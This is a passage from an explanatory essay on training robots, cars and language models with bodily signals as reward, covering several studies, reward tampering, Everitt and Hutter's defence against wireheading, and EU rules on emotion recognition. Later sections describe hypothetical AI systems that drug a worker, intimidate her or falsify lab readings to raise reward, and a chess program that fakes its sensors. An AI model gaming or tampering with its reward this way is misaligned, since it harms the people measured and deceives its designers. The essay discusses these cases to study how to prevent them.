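| **The same, plus an engineer's detailed rewards** | 25% | 54% |

The researchers call the results with brain signals comparable to those with detailed rewards. That is generous, since by the end the arm succeeded only about three quarters as often with brain signals as with detailed rewards. But the brain signals clearly helped, because the arm learned almost nothing without either.

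The second study gave the arm longer to train and varied the weight on the brain signals:

| Weight on brain signals | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 22% | 2.5 |
| **0.1** | 33% | 3.0 |
| **0.2** | 30% | 3.7 |
| **0.3** | 37% | 2.4 |
| **0.4** | 26% | 3.4 |
| **0.5** | 14% | 1.9 |

At a weight of 0.5, the arm did worse than it did without brain signals. The researchers think it became too cautious. That would also explain why it had the fewest collisions, although collisions varied so much between attempts that the low number could be due to chance. But in the first study, the largest weight tested, 0.7, worked best.

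A brain signal does not indicate how much weight it should get relative to completing the task. The researchers chose the weight that led to the most successes, so they used the task to judge the signal. That is sensible when everyone agrees on the task, but it would not help anyone who hoped to learn from the signal what the task should be.

A more serious limitation is that nobody watched the simulated arm. To give the arm useful feedback, a program would have to play back a recorded error response whenever the arm made a mistake, which it could do only if someone had already specified what counted as a mistake. Recordings played regardless of what the arm did would carry no information about its movements. The experiments therefore show at most that an arm can learn from feedback as noisy as a brain recording. They do not show that the arm learned what people would think of its movements,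 such as how close to the cereal box they would like it to go. The 2017 experiment is better evidence on that point because people were reacting to the robot that was learning from them.

### Pulse and surprise behind the wheel

An error-related potential comes too late to prevent the mistake that caused it, but signs of alarm can appear earlier. In McDuff and Kapoor's *Visceral Machines* (2018), four people each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. When someone is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood away from the fingers and the pulse wave there narrows. In one recording, the pulse wave narrowed before the driver hit a wall.

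McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the size of the pulse wave from what the driver could see. A car learning to drive by itself then received

reward = *λ* × task reward + (1 − *λ*) × predicted pulse size

so that calm scenes earned more than alarming ones. The car learned best with *λ* around 0.25. With too much weight on the pulse, it avoided collisions by hardly moving. A parked car is very calming, but it doesn't get anyone out of a maze.

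To test whether the pulse merely tracked the distance to the nearest wall, the researchers replaced it with a reward based on the exact distance, and the car did worse. They suggest that the network had also picked up on other dangers, such as turning too fast.

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, did something similar with brain waves. They recruited 32 people to drive in virtual reality but excluded 12 who got motion sickness or did not engage enough. The other 20 followed a car that braked without warning. About 300 to 500 milliseconds after it braked, their brains produced a wave called the P3, which tends to follow surprising events. The P3 was larger when they had to brake themselves than when a computer braked for them.

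A network learned to predict from images of the road whether this response would be strong, and was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then subtracted the predicted probability of a strong response from a self-driving car's reward. Because they used predictions, nobody had to wear electrodes while the car was learning. The car also lost 100 points for a collision and 1 for standing still.

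The researchers compared this method with plain reinforcement learning and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people say which of two driving clips they prefer. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect how much of the route the car completed and how often it crashed.

| Training | Sudden braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain reinforcement learning** | 16 | 45 |
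| **With people's choices between clips** | 66 | 49 |
| **With predicted brain responses** | 79 | 57 |

In the braking task, training on brain responses worked much better than plain reinforcement learning. It also beat training on people's choices between clips by 13 points, but that lead is far less certain, because each method had only five training runs and the scores seem to have varied by 30 to 40 points between runs. Brain responses have a practical advantage, since the researchers could collect them while people drove, whereas three people spent about ten hours in total choosing between clips.

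Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two situations and that the network's predictions are specific to each. It would also help to repeat McDuff and Kapoor's check, because a car might do equally well with a penalty whenever the car in front is close. In that case, the brain recordings would only have led to something engineers already know.

### Mouse and eye movements

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually learn from people's explicit judgements of their answers. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), 59 online workers asked chatbots about topics of their choice. Ten times a second, a website recorded each worker's mouse position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. In about half the tasks, workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

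The researchers trained programs to predict these preferences, then used the predictions to train eight small language models to give answers more like the preferred ones. A larger model, GPT-4.1 mini, rated their answers from 1 to 10. The last column gives the average improvement over the same models without this training.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy of predictions | Improvement in rating |
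|---|---|---|
| **Text of the answers** | 55% | 0.12 |
| **Eye movements** | 61% | 0.11 |
| **Mouse movements** | 63% | 0.35 |
| **Both kinds of movement** | 64% | 0.19 |
| **Workers' own stated choices** | (not predicted) | 0.11 |

The most accurate predictions did not produce the best language models. The researchers suspect that noise in the eye-tracking data was to blame.

The last row does not establish that people's preferences can be inferred more accurately from mouse movements than from their stated choices. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the training method gave extra weight to confident predictions and the workers' choices came with no measure of confidence. The programs had also learned what mouse movements mean from those same choices. As with any calibrated signal, a consistent error in what people said would reappear in the preferences inferred from the mouse.

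Mouse movement is behaviour rather than physiology, but it raises the same problem of interpretation. Workers tended to read further through answers they liked, but they also had to move the mouse over a long answer to scroll through it, whether they liked it or not.

Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse and eye movements without consent. This worry is reasonable because companies could collect mouse movements from nearly all users, including the many who never rate an answer.

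### What the signals label

Each of these signals responds to something narrower than a person's values, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Signal | What it mainly responds to | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Error-related potential** | A mistake that the person notices | A robot leaves the gas on and nobody sees |
| **P3 wave** | A surprising event | The car in front stops to let a child cross |
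| **Narrower pulse wave** | Alarm | A passenger is frightened by a safe but steep road |
| **Mouse and eye movements** | Attention | Someone rereads an answer because it is confusing |

The error-related potential looks closest to a value, because noticing a mistake involves judging that something went wrong. That judgment depends on what the person expected or was trying to do. Suppose the woman who gave up smoking asks a household robot for a cigarette after a bad shift, and it brings her a pen. Her brain would probably register a mistake, and a robot that learned from the signal would bring a cigarette next time. The signal would accurately reflect what she had asked for, but it would count against the pen even though the pen was better for her and she would still say she meant to quit.

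This matters less for a robot arm moving a can, because the person watching wants the can moved and has no reason to regret it. The signals are most useful when people already agree on the goal and the machine only needs to learn how to reach it.

### When a machine can change the signal

In all these experiments, the machine had little way to change the signal other than by performing the task better or worse. It could not touch anyone's body, and in most cases no person was present while it learned. A system that worked with people every day would have many more ways to raise its reward.

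Suppose a company wants its staff to be less stressed. It gives an AI system one point of reward for every unit by which a worker's cortisol falls. The figures are invented:

| What the system does | Fall in cortisol, and so reward | Effect on the worker |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0 | None |
| **Improves her job, for example by ending her night shifts** | 2 | Helps her |
| **Gives her a drug that blocks the production of cortisol** | 10 | Harms her |

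The system picks the drug because 10 is more than 2 and its reward does not include the harm to her. It has read her cortisol correctly and made no calculation errors, and it can make this choice without any intent to hurt her.

Cortisol has little or no relation to happiness over a year of ordinary life, so it would be a poor choice of reward. But a better signal would not solve the problem. Even if lower cortisol had always gone with a better working life in the company's records, that could be just because nobody on the staff had ever taken the drug. The records would show what a fall in cortisol means after a change in someone's job, but not after a drug. Even a perfect measure of distress would reward a system for keeping the worker heavily sedated.

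The company could try to patch the reward, but each patch would work only against tricks that someone had thought of. A penalty for using the drug would have to be more than 8 points, or the system would still choose the drug. If no fall could earn more than 2 points, the drug and the better job would earn the same reward, so the system might choose whichever was cheaper. The company could also reward the system when the worker says she feels well, but then the system could gain by making her afraid to complain.

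Someone who is paid based on the worker's cortisol reading has a reason to give her the drug. A doctor who measures her cortisol only to find out how she is has no such reason, because the drug would make the test useless.

The system might not need to involve the worker at all. If it could alter the laboratory's software to report that her cortisol had fallen by 50 units, it would get more reward than it could by giving her any drug. Researchers call this reward tampering, or wireheading, a name that comes from experiments like the one in which rats stimulated their own brains. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of learning agents, says wireheading is almost by definition the most rational choice for a system whose goal is to maximise its reward.

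That conclusion assumes that the system pursues reward itself, rather than just repeating what earned reward in the past, and that it can foresee what tampering would do. The robot arms in the 2025 studies had no opportunity to tamper and no way to discover one. A system that could plan a worker's shifts, order her medicines and manage her test results might have an opportunity and be able to discover it.

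### Steiner's objection about normal context

One way to try to avoid these problems is to define human values more carefully in terms of the brain. Researchers would find out what physically happens in people's brains when their values are satisfied, and an AI system would try to bring about that state. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, objected to a proposal of this kind in an online discussion. He pointed out that people mostly want things to happen in the world, not for their brains to be in a certain state. A mother wants her son to recover from his illness, and a drug that made her feel as if he had would not give her what she wants.

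The system would therefore need to identify the circumstances in which the brain state counts. Steiner calls these circumstances the normal human context. The mother's relief counts if it comes from seeing her son get better, but not if it comes from an injection.

It is hard to say what makes a context normal. Forbidding direct interference with the brain is not enough, because people already take heroin without any help from AI. Forbidding drugs would go too far, since people with Addison's disease need medicine to replace missing cortisol. Some harmful changes also involve no drugs. A system could lower a widower's distress by keeping him away from everyone who might mention his wife. Seeing some friends and not others is normal, but he may want to grieve.

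Steiner concludes that the system's model of a normal context would have to include judgements about value, probably learned in part from how people behave. The definition would then no longer rest on the brain alone. He also worries about people's views on how they should make decisions or what makes someone the same person over time. A system that learned from behaviour could treat these views the same way as a liking for tasty food, but one that started from brain states might treat them very differently.

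A defender of the proposal replied that all these concerns must be computed somewhere in the brain, so a definition based on the brain need not leave any out. This is probably true, but an addict's brain contains both his craving and his wish to be rid of it, and researchers would still have to decide which to count. The discussion nevertheless left Steiner more optimistic about learning from the brain, as long as the system uses what it finds there to work out what people want in the world.

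### Treating reward as evidence

The doctor who measures cortisol to find out how the worker is doing uses the reading as evidence. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to build a learning system that treats its reward the same way. This resembles Wentworth and Lorell's view of people's reward signals, except that the system's reward is evidence about what its designer values.

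Everitt and Hutter's main example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable program will try to win, but a much more capable one may learn that it can alter its own sensors so that they always report 1. Their program instead uses the reward to learn which positions the designer considers good, and then tries to reach those positions.

Treating reward as evidence is not enough by itself, because a program can also tamper with evidence. Suppose the program is unsure whether the designer wants it to lose:

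| What the designer might want | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The program should not lose** | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| **The program should lose** | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the program loses on purpose and sets its sensors to report 1, the evidence will indicate that the designer wanted it to lose. Judged by that evidence, losing is worth 1 and staying in a neutral position is worth 0, so the program loses and fakes the evidence that losing was right.

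Everitt and Hutter prevent this by limiting which actions the program may take. The program makes two predictions about each state of the world:

- *B*(reading | state) is the probability that its sensors will report a given reward.
- *C*(reading | state) is the probability of that reward if it honestly reflected the designer's values, judging by what the program currently believes about them.

An action is allowed only if *B* and *C* agree for every possible reading in every state the action might lead to. Faking a reward of 1 fails this test because the program assigns probability 1 to its sensors reporting 1, but only a one-third probability to losing being worth 1.

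Planning to look at evidence should not change what one expects to learn from it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing the milk should convince someone that it is there, but deciding to open the door or holding up a picture of milk should not.

They prove that, for allowed actions, the value of an action *a* becomes

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) × *C*(*u*) × *u*(*s*)

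Here *s* is a state the action might lead to, *u* is one possible account of what the designer values, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. The formula no longer includes the reading, so the program gains nothing by changing it. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, less than the neutral position's 0.

The idea was also tested in a very small simulation with 20 states and ten possible accounts of what the designer valued. An ordinary learner always chose a state in which its sensors wrongly showed the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted learner could choose only states in which its sensors were accurate.

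The proof depends on four assumptions. The program takes only one action and receives one reward, whereas a real system would act many times. Its two predictions agree whenever its sensors are working properly, though Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this outside simple cases. At least one action passes the test. Finally, sensors go wrong only if the program deliberately interferes with them, so the proof does not cover accidents or tampering by other people.

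For bodily signals, the most important assumption in their model is that the reward starts out correct. Someone looks at the state of the world and issues a reward equal to its true value, and the only danger is that the program corrupts this reward on its way to the sensors. A chess referee can issue such a reward because everyone agrees on who won, but a cortisol test cannot. After the worker takes the drug, the test correctly shows that her cortisol is low. If the system treats that reading as the true value of her situation, the drug passes the consistency test, and the system learns that she values low cortisol.

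Like the doctor, the system could instead treat her body as part of the sensor. It would then predict that her cortisol reading would be low after the drug but that an accurate indicator would show poor welfare, and it would reject the drug because of the mismatch. But to make the second prediction, the system must already know something about her welfare that it did not learn from cortisol. Everitt and Hutter show how a system can avoid corrupting good evidence about values, but someone still has to supply that evidence and specify what it is evidence of.

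### The EU's rules on inferring emotions

The European Union already restricts some uses of bodily signals. Its AI Act has banned AI systems that recognise emotions in workplaces and schools since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The ban appears not to cover inferring people's intentions.

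Part of the reason for the ban is scientific. *Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems*, on ai-act-law.eu, cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person is not consistent. It also lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and results that may not hold in new settings. The systems lack specificity because several states of mind can produce the same signal. The other reason for the ban is that employers and schools have power over the people they would be measuring.

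The company that rewarded a system for lowering cortisol might break this rule if it used the readings to infer how distressed its workers felt, though it could try to claim the medical exception. A factory that recorded error-related potentials to train its robots might not be covered by the ban, because noticing a mistake is not obviously an emotion.

Outside workplaces and schools, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending law, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The same law left existing bans in place, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

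The legal scholar Roberto Caso thinks the ban is much too narrow. His *In the name of security (against science)* (2025) argues that the EU doubts the science behind emotion recognition in general but forbids it only in very limited cases. Caso is right that a system too unreliable for an office does not become reliable in a shop. The difference in power is a better reason to treat the two places differently, because a customer can usually walk out, while an employee who refuses to wear a sensor may lose her job.
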